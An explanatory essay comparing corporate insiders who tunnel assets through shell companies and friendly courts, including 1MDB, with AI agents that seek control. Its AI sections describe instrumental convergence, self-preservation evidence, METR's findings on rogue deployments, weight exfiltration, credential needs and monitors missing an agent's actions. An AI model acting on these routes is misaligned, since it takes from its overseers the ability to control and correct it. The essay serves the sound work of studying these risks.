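# What Expropriating Insiders and Control-Seeking AI Agents Need from the Outside World

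## Two kinds of taker and what each depends on

In corporate finance, expropriation occurs when those who control a firm take its assets or profits at the expense of its other owners or creditors. In most countries, a single family or large shareholder controls even the big listed companies, and economists regard expropriation, much of it legal, as the central conflict inside such firms. Since the late 2000s, AI safety researchers have studied another kind of taker, an AI system that acquires resources or freedom of action against the wishes of the people it works for.

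Some security specialists already treat human and AI insiders together. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define a human insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting legitimate access in potentially harmful ways, and note that the definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". The two are alike in how they gain access, but it is much less clear that they are alike in what they need afterwards. A human insider who strips a company needs somewhere to keep the money, courts that let the taking stand, and protection from prosecution, whereas an AI system first needs a machine to run on.

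### Tunneling and what it costs

Suppose a woman controls a listed manufacturer through a 30% stake and also owns all of a private company. She has the manufacturer sell a plant worth 100 to the private company for 40. The manufacturer loses 60. She bears 18 of that loss through her shares, but her private company gains 60, so she comes out 42 ahead, which is the amount the other shareholders lose. The sale has a contract, a price and perhaps a plausible business reason.

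This is tunneling, which means expropriation through loans, asset sales, transfer prices (the prices that companies in one group charge each other) and other transactions that favour the controlling insider. The word comes from the Czech Republic, where it described the removal of assets as if through an underground tunnel. Johnson, La Porta and colleagues (2000), in *Tunnelling*, distinguish two forms. In one, the controller moves resources out of the firm by dealing with herself, as in the sale of the plant. In the other, she enlarges her own share of the firm without moving resources out, for instance by issuing new shares on terms that dilute everyone else. They exclude incompetent management, jobs for relatives and wasteful investment, which also cost shareholders money but do not transfer it to the controller.

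Someone who owns shares in both the buyer and the seller can be tempted to make the buyer overpay. In *The law and economics of self-dealing*, Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2008) asked lawyers around the world about an imaginary Mr. James, who owns 60% of one company and 90% of another that sells it idle trucks. Every $100 of overpayment lowers the value of his stake in the buyer by $60 and raises the value of his stake in the seller by $90, so he gains $30. Djankov and colleagues found that no society bans all such deals, perhaps because many dealings between a company and its controllers make economic sense. Virtually no society leaves the matter to the market either. Instead, laws make self-dealing expensive to varying degrees.

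The standard model of how much an insider takes starts from that expense. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues (2002), in *Investor Protection and Corporate Valuation*, consider a firm under one controlling shareholder, who owns a fraction *a* of it. Before paying dividends she diverts a fraction *s* of the profits to herself. Diverting costs her something, since she has to set up intermediary companies, take legal risks and so on, and the cost rises faster the more she takes. In the simplest version it equals ½*ks*² per unit of profit, where *k* measures how well the law protects the other shareholders. Her total take, per unit of profit, is

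*U* = *a*(1 − *s*) + *s* − ½*ks*²

The first term is her part of the dividends, the second is what she diverts, and the third is the cost of diverting it. A little more diversion brings her one unit for each unit taken, but she gives up *a* in dividends, so the gain is 1 − *a*. The extra cost is *ks*. She stops where the two are equal:

*s* = (1 − *a*)/*k*

A controller with 30% of the shares (*a* = 0.3) diverts 35% of profits when *k* = 2, 10% when *k* = 7, and all of them once *k* drops to 0.7. A larger stake also restrains her, because more of what she takes is already hers. With *a* = 0.6 and *k* = 2, she diverts 20%.

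La Porta and colleagues tested the model on 539 large firms in 27 wealthy economies. As the model predicts, investors valued firms more highly where the law protected minority shareholders better and where the controller owned a larger share of the cash flow. The support is indirect because nobody observes *s* itself, and share prices reflect what investors expect to lose. The model also assumes a quadratic cost for convenience, which means the first small theft costs almost nothing and every controller who owns less than the whole firm takes something.

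In the original paper, *k* stands for the law that protects shareholders. The same reasoning applies to anything else that changes what a taker expects to lose by taking. Havens, friendly courts and political protection all work by lowering *k*. A haven is a jurisdiction that shields assets or people from the authorities and courts of the place where the taking happened, which makes victims less likely to recover anything. Friendly courts remove much of the legal risk, and judges in several rich countries have let tunneling stand on reasoned grounds. Political protection makes prison less likely because people who hold state power shield the taker from investigation, prosecution or extradition.

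The formula can also be used to calculate what such help is worth. After costs, the controller with 30% of the shares gains 12.25% of profits from diversion when *k* is 2, and 3.5% when *k* is 7. She would therefore pay up to 8.75% of the firm's profits to anyone who could lower *k* from 7 to 2. An insider without such help can still divert profits, but a smaller share of them.

### Agents that seek control

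*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt as it works through tasks of many steps, and act on its environment with little to no human oversight. It may create files, take actions on the web or delegate work to other agents. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) uses a simpler definition: agents are roughly systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that behave in whatever ways they believe will best achieve those goals. Neither definition mentions consciousness or feeling.

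A control-seeking AI agent is an AI system that acts to gain or keep resources and freedom of action against its principals' wishes, whatever its final goal. A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an agent, human or AI, is supposed to act. The definition does not require greed or consciousness, because an agent has a reason to get things that are useful for almost any goal, even if nobody gave it a desire for them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument, known as instrumental convergence, in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012.

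An agent told to keep a warehouse's stock costs low for a year can't control costs from April onwards if someone switches it off in March. More processing power would let it compare more plans, money would buy processing power, and wider access to the firm's accounts would let it use suppliers it cannot now reach. Staying on and gaining these resources would help the agent, though neither is part of its goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that when a goal requires an agent to keep running for some time, it follows logically that stopping it early reduces how much of the goal it achieves, even if it has no separate drive to survive. An agent asked to translate a single page has far less reason to still be running next month.

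Tarsney tries to make this claim exact. He imagines an agent that maximises expected utility and whose utility function is drawn at random, without favouring any outcome. Roughly, an instrumental goal is convergent if most such draws make it rational to pursue. Power meets this definition to some degree, but Tarsney also proves that many pairs of options cannot be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals. Whether the warehouse agent gains more power from a larger budget or from more passwords depends on the warehouse. The prediction of power-seeking is firmer for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which few office agents have.

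Another philosopher, David Thorstad, raises a more basic objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He argues that even if power would help an agent reach its goals, it does not follow that the agent will pursue it. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI agent may likewise have several goals that check one another. Thorstad's main target is the claim that agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity. That claim is far stronger than the definition above, which a system could meet by holding on to a few processors overnight. But his distinction between having a reason to seek power and acting on it applies at the small scale too. Instrumental convergence gives agents a reason to take, but whether actual systems act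 on that reason is a question for experiment.

The experiments so far are hard to interpret. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence "weakly plausible" for self-preservation and "speculative" for autonomous replication, since the only two studies of replication had conflicting results. These labels grade the quality of the evidence and are not probabilities. No study scored well on whether its results would carry over to real deployment, and the models tested are now old.

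More recently, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to see whether agents working inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, which METR defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) recounts that David Rein, a tester who worked inside Anthropic, found broad permissions, cloud jobs that nobody monitored, and models that were nonetheless "comically bad" at key parts of the process. The companies could redact material and withdraw silently,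 so the published findings may make them look somewhat better than they are. Even so, METR's findings suggest that the main obstacle was what the agents could do and sustain, since they plausibly already had a motive.

### Staying inside or leaving

An agent must first sustain its own operation, which depends on compute, model weights and credentials. Compute is the processors, memory, power and network on which an AI model runs. Model weights are the file of numbers that constitutes a trained model, and anyone who has both the file and enough compute can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others guard them closely. A credential is a password, key, token or account that makes a system accept an actor's commands. Without credentials, an agent may be running on a powerful machine and still be unable to control it.

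Copying a model's weights can be harder to detect than taking a factory, because the original weights stay where they were. When the controller sells herself the plant, it disappears from the manufacturer's books, and a careful auditor can ask why.

An agent that seeks more than its principals allow can stay within the firm's systems or leave them. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* distinguishes these cases. In a rogue internal deployment, the model runs inside the developer's own datacenter without the usual safety measures. The weights and processors are already there, so the agent needs access to them and a way to go unnoticed. In a rogue external deployment, a copy of the weights leaves the datacenter and runs on hardware the developer does not control. That copy is harder to stop, but the agent also needs a way to move a very large file out, a new supply of compute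 and, unless someone else pays, enough income to cover the bill.

Redwood Research suspects that internal rogue deployments may be the bigger problem, because simple limits on outgoing data could make the theft of weights easy to detect. With an internal deployment, the developer has the advantage of knowing where the datacenter is and can shut it all down, though at great expense. A third possibility is that an agent seeks control without any rogue deployment, while doing its authorised job, and the monitors are all switched on but miss what it does.

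Human insiders face a similar choice. A controller who stays can tunnel a little out of the firm every year, but she and her house remain within reach of the local courts. A controller who flees with the money gives up the firm and depends on whoever takes her in.

The two takers are less alike in what holds them back. Control of the company already gives the human insider most of what she needs to take: a board that approves the sale and a company to receive the plant. She holds back because the more she takes, the more she stands to lose, and she minds losing money and going to prison. It is doubtful that this restraint carries over to AI. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) applies the economics of principals and agents to AI and warns that incentive design, monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented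 speed and scale. A fine would do little to deter a system that owns nothing. People who discover what an agent is doing can still defeat it, but they do so by removing inputs it needs, as when they revoke a credential, delete a copy or cut the power.

The contrast to test is that an insider is limited by what they would lose if caught, while an agent is limited by whether it can get every input it needs to run. The insider's losses add up, so they can offset a larger one by reducing another. For example, an insider without a haven may make do with a friendly minister. An agent can't replace one necessary input with another. If it needs four and has an independent 80% chance of getting each, its chance of getting all four is about 41%, and if it can't get one, the other three are no use to it.

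Evidence about either kind of taker could overturn this contrast. Some insiders may fail because they lack a single service, such as a bank willing to accept the money, and some agents may be able to replace every input easily. An agent might also take less than it could because taking more makes shutdown more likely. Its choice of how much to take would then be much like the controller's.

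## Offshore accounts and shell companies

When a controller sells herself the firm's plant for less than it is worth, anyone who looks up the buyer will find her name. The other shareholders can sue her, and a court can order her to return the plant. To keep it safely, she has to control it without owning it on paper.

Expropriating insiders usually take money out of the firm under a pretext, pass it through companies and people who own it in name only, and leave it in an account or property that no public record connects to the insiders.

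### From the firm to a hidden owner

The insider needs a pretext because somebody at the firm has to approve the payment and somebody at its bank has to send it. In 2002 Kenya's government invited bids for a new passport printing system, and a French firm offered to supply one for €6 million. The government instead signed a €31.89 million contract with Anglo-Leasing and Finance, an unknown British company registered at a post office box in Liverpool. Anglo-Leasing proposed to subcontract the work to the same French firm. Investigators could not find out who controlled Anglo-Leasing, according to *The Puppet Masters* (van der Does de Willebois, Halter and colleagues, 2011), a review of large-scale corruption for the World Bank and the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. An inflated contract also lets the insider claim that she merely struck a bad bargain. She still needs colleagues who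 will sign it and auditors who will accept the paperwork.

The payment goes to a shell company, a legal entity with no real business that people use to hold assets or move money. Anyone can buy one online within hours or days for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, as Findley, Gullo and colleagues explain in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (2022). The seller is usually a corporate service provider, which forms companies and often supplies them with an address and directors. The shell becomes the money's new legal owner. Shareholders who want the money back must first prove that the insider controls the shell, then pursue a company they have never dealt with.

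It is easy to prove that an insider owns a company if her name is in the company register, so she has nominees appear there instead. A nominee holds shares or a directorship in name only, and may be a lawyer who does this for many clients or a cousin who signs documents without question. The insider remains the beneficial owner, the person who actually controls and profits from the asset. Van der Does de Willebois and colleagues want authorities to look for actual control and benefit, because people can easily get around a fixed ownership threshold. If a bank has to identify only those who hold more than 25% of a company, an insider can put 20% in the name of each of five relatives, and the bank will not have to identify anyone.

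Spreading the structure over several countries can slow an investigation. When a company is incorporated in one country and run from another, an investigator may have to request its papers from the first, learn that they are in the second, and start again. If another company owns that one, the investigator may have to make another round of requests. Meanwhile, the insider can move the money with one instruction to a bank.

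The money ends up in an account in the last company's name, or the company spends it on a house, a painting or shares. Some insiders add an asset-protection trust, which protects the assets only to the extent that courts uphold it. The insider needs a banker at this stage, and often a lawyer or an estate agent. The banker sees the money move, unlike the seller of a shell company.

All this is cheap compared with what an insider can gain. In La Porta and colleagues' model, the controller would pay 8.75% of profits for outside help. If her firm earns $10 million a year, that is $875,000, hundreds of times the price of a typical shell. A shell alone will seldom help her that much, but after buying one she would have plenty left to pay nominees, lawyers and bankers.

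Van der Does de Willebois and colleagues collected 150 corruption cases, going back to 1980, in which a senior official or someone with similar influence had hidden behind at least one legal structure. The cases involved about $56.4 billion and 817 structures, of which at least 593 were companies, 43 were trusts and 40 were foundations. At least 112 of the schemes crossed borders. A professional intermediary had set up or run a structure in 72 of the 91 cases where the researchers had enough information to tell.

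The United States had 102 of the structures, more than any other country, followed by the British Virgin Islands with 91. The United States also led in bank accounts, with 107 structures holding accounts there, compared with 76 in Switzerland. Part of this lead may be due to the researchers' reliance on documents in English, since American and British authorities bring many of the cases that produce them. The researchers also included only cases with a hidden structure, so the sample can't show how often corrupt officials operate without one.

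### The money that left 1MDB

1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB) was a development fund owned by the Malaysian state. Taxpayers rather than minority shareholders bore its losses, but the money left by much the same route. In September 2009 the fund was to put $1 billion into a joint venture with PetroSaudi, an oil company. On 30 September it ordered Deutsche Bank's Malaysian arm to send $300 million to the joint venture's account at J.P. Morgan in Switzerland and $700 million to an account at RBS Coutts, also in Switzerland. The two payment orders gave account numbers but not the account holders' names.

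The Coutts account belonged to a company called Good Star. Good Star's beneficial owner was the financier Low Taek Jho, known as Jho Low, according to an American court complaint that Euromoney's *1MDB net widens to Deutsche and JPMorgan* summarises. Compliance staff at Deutsche Bank asked questions about the payments, but the money went through. Another $330 million followed in 2011, bringing the total to $1.03 billion, the amount Malaysia later demanded from Coutts.

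The larger alleged diversions came later. In July 2016 American prosecutors filed 16 complaints, announced in the US Department of Justice's *United States Seeks to Recover more than $1 Billion Obtained from Corruption*. They alleged that in 2012 officials of the fund and their associates diverted more than $1.3 billion of bond money to Swiss accounts of Aabar Investments PJS Limited, a British Virgin Islands company. A genuine subsidiary of an Abu Dhabi state company had almost the same name, so the recipient would have looked like a plausible business partner to a banker who glanced at the payment. Prosecutors also alleged that more than $1.2 billion from another bond went missing in 2013, and that the conspirators circulated money through several shell companies' accounts to make the PetroSaudi venture look profitable. They first put the total diverted between 2009 and 2015 at more than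 $3.5 billion, and the Department later raised it to more than $4.5 billion. Low denies wrongdoing.

Most of the professionals who handled this money could work openly. Global Witness, an organisation that investigates corruption, blames banks for ignoring clear warning signs and keeping profitable clients, although existing rules should have stopped them. Lawyers handled hundreds of millions of dollars from the scheme, but no law required them to check it. The law also didn't require the auditors to raise the alarm when they heard increasingly suspect excuses about where the fund's billions were.

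### Buying a company without showing a passport

A shell company hides its owner only if the seller doesn't know who the owner is or won't tell. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, therefore requires that authorities be able to trace every shell company to its real owner. Findley and colleagues report an experiment testing whether sellers comply.

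In 2010 and 2011 the experimenters emailed 3,773 corporate service providers around the world, posing as 21 invented consultants with common male names from different countries. Each consultant said he wanted to limit his liability, pay less tax and keep his affairs confidential, and asked what a company would cost and which identity documents he would have to send. Most providers received two emails at least three months apart, and the experimenters sent 7,146 in total. They counted a provider as non-compliant if it would form the company without any identification.

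About three in five emails to providers got no answer. Of the providers who replied, 22% asked for no identification. Counting those who didn't reply, a customer would have needed to write to about 11 providers to get one offer of an untraceable company. The figure was more than 25 in offshore centres but only around 10 in the rich countries of the OECD. American providers rarely answered, but 274 of the 660 who did were ready to sell without identification. Using data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries, Allred, Findley and colleagues also found OECD providers less compliant in *Anonymous shell companies*.

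The experimenters varied the emails at random to test what makes sellers careful, and found that very little did. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that mentioning international law had no significant effect. When a customer offered a premium, compliance fell. When he looked like a corruption risk, fewer providers answered him, but compliance also fell.

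In a second round of about 5,400 emails in 2020 and 2021, the share that drew an offer that required no identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that drew a demand for authenticated documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different lists of providers, so the change may mean little. Still, a decade of new ownership rules had not made an anonymous company noticeably harder to buy. If regulators closed half of the careless sellers, a customer would need to send about 20 emails instead of 10 to get such an offer.

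An emailed offer to set up a shell company still has to result in a working company, which needs a bank account to receive transfers. The same team also asked banks to open accounts for shell companies and found that the banks' responses, too, depended remarkably little on how risky the customer looked.

### Where the route breaks

Banks are nonetheless the hardest part of the route to do without. Van der Does de Willebois and colleagues, who questioned 50 compliance staff at 25 banks, conclude that nobody could launder money on a significant scale without financial institutions. Inside a bank, a relationship manager wants to win the client and a compliance officer has to vet them. When the two disagree, most banks refer the decision to more senior staff, often a committee. One participant warned that bad things happen "when business holds the final say". On the best committees, the most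 senior compliance officer has a veto. Even then, one bank's refusal stops an insider only if she can't find another bank that will accept her.

Account-information exchange applies only after a bank has opened an account. Under the OECD's Common Reporting Standard, in use since 2017 and now in more than 100 jurisdictions, banks report foreigners' accounts to their local tax authority, which passes the data to the account holder's home country. If the holder is a shell company with no real business, the bank is supposed to report the people who control it, so a nominee who convinces the bank that they control the shell can defeat the system. The data go to tax officials, not to the shareholders whose money is in the account.

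Ownership registers were supposed to expose nominees. Britain opened a public register of beneficial owners in 2016 but for years did not check the entries, and Findley and colleagues found one that listed the owner as Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. Britain began requiring proof of identity in November 2025. The United States had passed a law requiring small companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in America.

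Leaks have revealed more about shell companies than registers have. In April 2016 newspapers began reporting on the Panama Papers, 11.5 million documents from the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca covering about 214,000 shell companies. In *The Value of Offshore Secrets*, O'Donovan, Wagner and Zeume (2019) used the documents to work out whom such companies serve. They matched the directors and executives of listed firms to names in the files, identified 338 firms as users, and compared their share prices around the leak with those of other firms. Exposure should have raised the users' share prices if insiders had mostly used the shells to steal from shareholders, since further theft would be harder, and lowered them if firms had mostly used the shells to pay bribes or avoid tax.

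After the leak, the exposed firms' share prices fell by 0.9% relative to other firms, a loss of $174 billion, or about $500 million per firm. Firms that did business in countries with a reputation for corruption lost more than others, as did firms that avoided tax. Weakly governed firms gained, as one would expect if their insiders had been stealing. So the shells were used both to steal from shareholders and to pay bribes and avoid tax on the firm's behalf. In the average firm, the bribes and tax savings were apparently worth more to shareholders than theft cost them, which gives shareholders of such firms little reason to demand openness. The average fall doesn't measure how much insiders took, because it nets gains against losses. Part of it may also reflect fines that investors expected.

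Mossack Fonseca had perhaps 5% to 10% of the market for shell companies, and 1.44% of listed firms used it. O'Donovan and colleagues infer from these figures that between 14% and 29% of listed firms use secret offshore vehicles. The estimate holds only if Mossack Fonseca's clients were typical and few firms bought from several providers at once.

A victim who has identified the right person can ask a court for a freezing order, which forbids a defendant to move or sell assets before judgment. 1MDB and four subsidiaries obtained one against Low and his father. The order did not keep the assets in place. The defendants breached it, and the court struck out their defence. In 2022 the companies won a default judgment of more than $3.7 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Court of Appeal revives 1MDB bid to challenge US$3.7b judgment* (2026). Freezing orders work better when they are served on the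 bank that holds the money, because its managers could lose their licence.

The companies now want to undo the judgment they won, because a full trial would let them seek wider remedies. The High Court refused their application in 2025 because it was made too late. On 19 October 2026 the Court of Appeal sent the application to a different High Court judge for a fresh hearing. Neither Low nor his father appeared.

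### What victims get back

American prosecutors recovered much of their share of the 1MDB money by suing the assets instead of their owner. The defendant in the US Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2020), for example, is a drawing by Jean-Michel Basquiat. In a civil forfeiture case, the government can win the asset without arresting or convicting its owner. Prosecutors have brought 44 such actions over 1MDB since 2016 and seized more than $1.7 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Recovers an Additional $20M in Misappropriated 1MDB Funds*.

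By June 2024 the United States had returned about $1.4 billion to Malaysia, according to the IRS's *Justice Department repatriates $1.4B misappropriated 1MDB funds to Malaysia* (2024). That is 31% of the $4.5 billion allegedly taken. Later agreements added more than $100 million, nearly $85 million and $20 million. The US Department of Justice announced that the first of these included about $67 million in property and bank accounts in Hong Kong, Switzerland and Singapore.

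Malaysia's own figures look much better, but they include a large amount of money that never passed through the thieves' hands. The Straits Times' *Malaysia denies report that fugitive financier Jho Low entered country* (2026) reports that the deputy finance minister gave parliament the figures in July 2026. Malaysia had recovered RM31.3 billion in assets linked to 1MDB and still had to pay RM20.1 billion of the fund's RM51.4 billion in obligations. The recovered assets were worth about $7.7 billion at that month's exchange rate, more than the alleged theft. Goldman Sachs, which had arranged the fund's bonds, agreed in 2020 to pay Malaysia $2.5 billion. Such payments compensate the victims and may make banks more careful, but they take nothing from the insider, who will be deterred only by what she expects to lose herself.

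Low is still at large, his whereabouts unknown according to The Straits Times. He faces charges in Malaysia and the United States. Singapore's warrants for his arrest also remain in force, and in June the country still had about $78 million tied to him and his family under seizure, according to South China Morning Post's *Singapore says Jho Low arrest warrants still in force* (2026). He has applied for an American pardon but was not among the 11 people President Trump pardoned around Independence Day, according to Malaysiakini's *No Trump pardon for Jho Low as US Independence Day fete ends* (2026). Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has promised to pursue him whatever Washington decides, according to South China Morning Post's *Anwar vows Malaysia to pursue Jho Low over 1MDB* (2026).

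Few thefts attract this much effort. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in 2016 that authorities in the EU had frozen or seized 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1%. The estimate covers all types of crime, and nobody knows the total proceeds precisely. No one appears to publish a comparable rate for what insiders take from companies, much of which is legal. If the same confiscation rate applied to insiders, they would keep about $99 of every $100 they took.

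### Where money goes when a haven tightens

Governments have put more pressure on small offshore centres than on one another. Findley and colleagues describe a database of laws against dirty money in 61 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2015. In 2000 most offshore centres had weaker laws than the large economies, but by 2015 many had stricter ones, at least on paper. The laws seem to matter somewhat. In 2010, sellers of shell companies tended to be more careful in places whose laws scored better, but the scores explain only about a sixth of the variation in how careful sellers were. Among the major centres, the United States had by far the widest gap between its laws and what its sellers did.

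The best evidence that money moves in response to information-sharing rules comes from bank deposits. In 2009 the G20 countries threatened tax havens with sanctions unless they signed treaties to share bank information on request. The economists Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman compared deposits before and after the treaties and found in 2014 that tax evaders had mostly moved their money to havens that had no treaty with their own country, rather than bringing it home. The least cooperative havens therefore gained deposits. Elisa Casi and colleagues found in 2020 that foreign deposits in offshore centres fell after the Common Reporting Standard was introduced, while the United States, which has not joined the standard, became a more attractive place to hold them.

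These depositors were mainly hiding income from tax authorities, and someone hiding stolen assets may behave differently. She has more to lose if someone finds the account, so she has a reason to move the money sooner. But a transfer leaves records at two banks, and the new bank may ask where the money came from. Once a court has frozen the account, she can no longer move the money.

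## Courts that let a taking stand

An insider doesn't need to hide what she took if no court will make her give it back. Johnson and colleagues describe three cases from France, Italy and Belgium in which minority shareholders knew who had taken what, sued, and recovered nothing. Legal experts and textbooks treat the cases as typical of those countries' law. Johnson and colleagues attribute the outcomes to the judges' legal reasoning rather than to neglect or incompetence, and their account involves no bribes. In the diversion model, such a ruling lowers *k*, and the insider pays only her legal fees.

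### Three lawful takings

The Peronnet family controlled a French company, SARL Peronnet. They set up another company, SCI, owned only by family members. SCI bought land, borrowed money to build a warehouse and leased the warehouse to SARL Peronnet, whose rent repaid the loan. SAICO, a minority shareholder, argued that the opportunity to build the warehouse had belonged to SARL Peronnet. The court disagreed. It reasoned that the lease had a legitimate business purpose because SARL Peronnet's sales had grown and SAICO had benefited from the growth, but it did not consider whether the rent was fair.

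Suppose the warehouse adds 50 a year to the company's profits before rent, and a fair rent would be 20. If the family charges 40, the company still gains 10, so the minority shareholders have suffered no loss. At a fair rent the company would have gained 30, but the other 20 goes to the family every year. A court that looks only for a loss won't detect this transfer.

Courts in all major legal systems judge directors by two principles. The duty of care requires a director to act as a reasonable, prudent person would in the same position. Under the business judgment rule, judges give directors the benefit of the doubt unless a plaintiff shows negligence or wilful wrongdoing. The duty of loyalty covers conflicts of interest and forbids insiders to profit at the expense of the company or its shareholders.

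Much depends on which duty the judge applies, because the duty determines who has to prove what. The French court in effect applied the duty of care, so SAICO would have had to show that the family acted only to benefit itself. British or American judges would have started from the family's conflict of interest and required the family to show that the lease resembled a deal between strangers, for instance through an independent valuation or approval by independent directors.

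In the Italian case, Sarcem, a Swiss machinery maker, owned 51% of Marcilli, another machinery maker, and two of Marcilli's directors owned the rest. After Sarcem's chief executive became Marcilli's president in 1982, the two directors resigned and went to court. They complained that Sarcem stopped Marcilli from exporting directly, resold Marcilli's machines under Sarcem's own trademark at too high a markup, overcharged Marcilli for services such as trade fairs, and paid it late. Italian law did not let them seek damages on Marcilli's behalf without Sarcem's consent, so they asked the court to appoint an investigator.

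The court ruled against the plaintiffs. It held that Sarcem was following a policy for the whole group of companies, and that Marcilli's president owed his duty to that group, which included Sarcem. The statutory rules on conflicts of interest didn't help the plaintiffs either. They covered only formal resolutions of the board or the shareholders' meeting, so an insider could avoid them by never putting the matter to a vote. Sarcem had acted through everyday business.

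The Belgian case looks the most like plunder. Minority shareholders of Barro said that its French parent, Flambo, had tried to pledge all of Barro as security for Flambo's own debts and had made Barro buy all the shares in a new Flambo issue. They also said Flambo had withdrawn a substantial sum from Barro's accounts without repaying it, diverted a contract with Rank Xerox, and used Barro's utilities without paying. Belgium had no statute on dealings within a group, so the court applied the business judgment rule. It held that a subsidiary could support its parent as long as the subsidiary was not in danger of bankruptcy. The court made future taking harder by forbidding further transfers without judicial review, but it ordered no compensation for past transfers and left Barro's board in place.

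In civil law countries such as France, Italy and Belgium, judges rely mainly on statutes. This makes the law predictable, but it also lets insiders design unfair deals that obey every written rule. In common law countries such as Britain and the United States, judges have more freedom to condemn an unfair deal that no legislator foresaw, but companies can be less sure what a court will allow. American insiders still have some latitude. For example, the business judgment rule protects most takeover defences, as well as pay packages that disinterested shareholders have approved.

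A controller can also profit by withholding information. Volkswagen, which owned 75% of Audi, bought out a small Audi shareholder at 145 marks a share, a price based on its own valuation. Two weeks later it paid a bank 220 marks a share for a 14% stake. Germany's supreme court refused to hear the small shareholder's complaint, on the grounds that a controlling shareholder owed the minority no duty of loyalty. Volkswagen did not have to reveal that it was negotiating with the bank.

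### Measuring the hurdles

Djankov and colleagues used their imaginary sale of idle trucks to measure how much the law differs between countries, which a handful of well-known cases can't show. They assumed that Mr. James, who controls both companies, makes every disclosure and obtains every approval that the law requires, and asked how hard it would still be for other shareholders to stop him or recover the money. Lawyers in 72 countries confirmed the answers, which describe the rules in force in May 2003.

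The resulting anti-self-dealing index runs from 0 to 1. Half of it measures whether, before the sale, disinterested shareholders must approve it, what James and the buyer must disclose, and whether an independent expert must review it. The other half measures what shareholders can do afterwards, including whether they can sue on the company's behalf, obtain evidence, hold James liable or have the sale cancelled. Common law countries average 0.66 and civil law countries 0.35. Singapore scores 1.00 and Ecuador 0.08. Rich countries don't score reliably higher than poor ones.

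The two groups differ most on whether a court can cancel the sale. In 66% of the civil law countries it cannot, and in another 28% the shareholders must first prove fraud. Djankov and colleagues consider Italy representative. Approval there is left to the directors who have no interest in the deal, although they owe their seats to James. James is not liable if he abstains from the vote.

Strong protection can come from outside the courts. In Britain, an independent adviser examines the sale before the other shareholders vote on it, but once they approve it, they will find it hard to challenge in court. Delaware, whose law governs many American companies, lets the board approve the sale, even with James taking part in the decision. But if a shareholder sues, the directors must prove that both the price and the process were entirely fair.

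Countries that score higher on the index tend to have larger stock markets and lower control premiums, the extra price that buyers pay for a controlling stake. Economists read that premium as a sign of what controllers expect to take for themselves. A score two standard deviations higher on the half of the index that covers hurdles before the sale is associated with a stock market larger by 32 percentage points of GDP, against an average of 59%, and a control premium nine points lower, against an average of 11%. These are correlations, though they hold after adjusting for national income and the speed of the courts. Switzerland is an exception, with rules that are very friendly to insiders and a very large stock market.

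The survey also shows why an insider might prefer to act in the open. If James follows the procedure but breaches his duties, the maximum prison term averages 1.9 years across the 72 countries. If his son, the buyer's chief executive, pushes the sale through without approval and James hides his interest, the maximum averages 4.6 years.

### When the judge is not independent

A strict law protects nobody if someone other than the judge decides how to apply it. In March 1998, Russia adopted a bankruptcy law modelled on Western standards. Any creditor could file against a company over a debt of less than $5,000 that was three months overdue, and the managers were supposed to lose control. The judge could order liquidation or "external management", a reorganisation led by a new manager, and did not have to follow the creditors' wishes.

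Lambert-Mogiliansky, Sonin and Zhuravskaya (2000), in *Capture of Bankruptcy*, argue that regional governors used this law to protect the managers it was meant to threaten. The commercial courts were federal but poorly funded, and governors often paid the judges' bonuses and helped their careers. A friendly judge could order external management and appoint someone from the existing management team. The order froze the company's debts and kept creditors from going to another court, while the same people kept running the firm. Creditors from outside the region lost out, above all the federal tax authorities.

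In one model, an independent judge makes managers restructure a failing company because they would otherwise lose control of it. A judge who obeys the governor has the opposite effect. The manager pays the governor for protection, which a solvent company would no longer need. To keep receiving the payments, the governor may block a restructuring even when the manager wants one.

To test the model, Lambert-Mogiliansky and colleagues assembled data on 17,475 industrial firms, of which 344 went into external management and 208 into liquidation between 1997 and mid-1999. They compared the firms as they were in 1996, before the proceedings began. Regional politics should have made no difference to either outcome if judges were independent, but if governors had captured the courts, a governor who was powerful or on bad terms with Moscow should have made external management more likely and liquidation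 less likely.

The data fit capture, since external management and liquidation both varied with regional politics, in opposite directions, as the model predicted. Firms under external management employed on average four times as many people as the typical firm in the national registry, and oil and gas companies produced more than half of their output. Most liquidated firms were smaller and in weak industries such as logging and textiles. The difference in size may be partly an artefact. The researchers had a complete official list of liquidated firms, but they found the firms under external management through news reports and other public announcements, which tend to cover large companies.

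The same pattern could have arisen with honest judges if governors were helping large firms avoid their debts in some other way, which would have driven the creditors to file for bankruptcy. Lambert-Mogiliansky and colleagues therefore checked whether external management changed anything inside the firms. Labour productivity grew no faster than in the rest of the industry, and there was only weak evidence of job cuts. But they had data for just the first year or so, and an honest reorganisation could easily take longer to show results.

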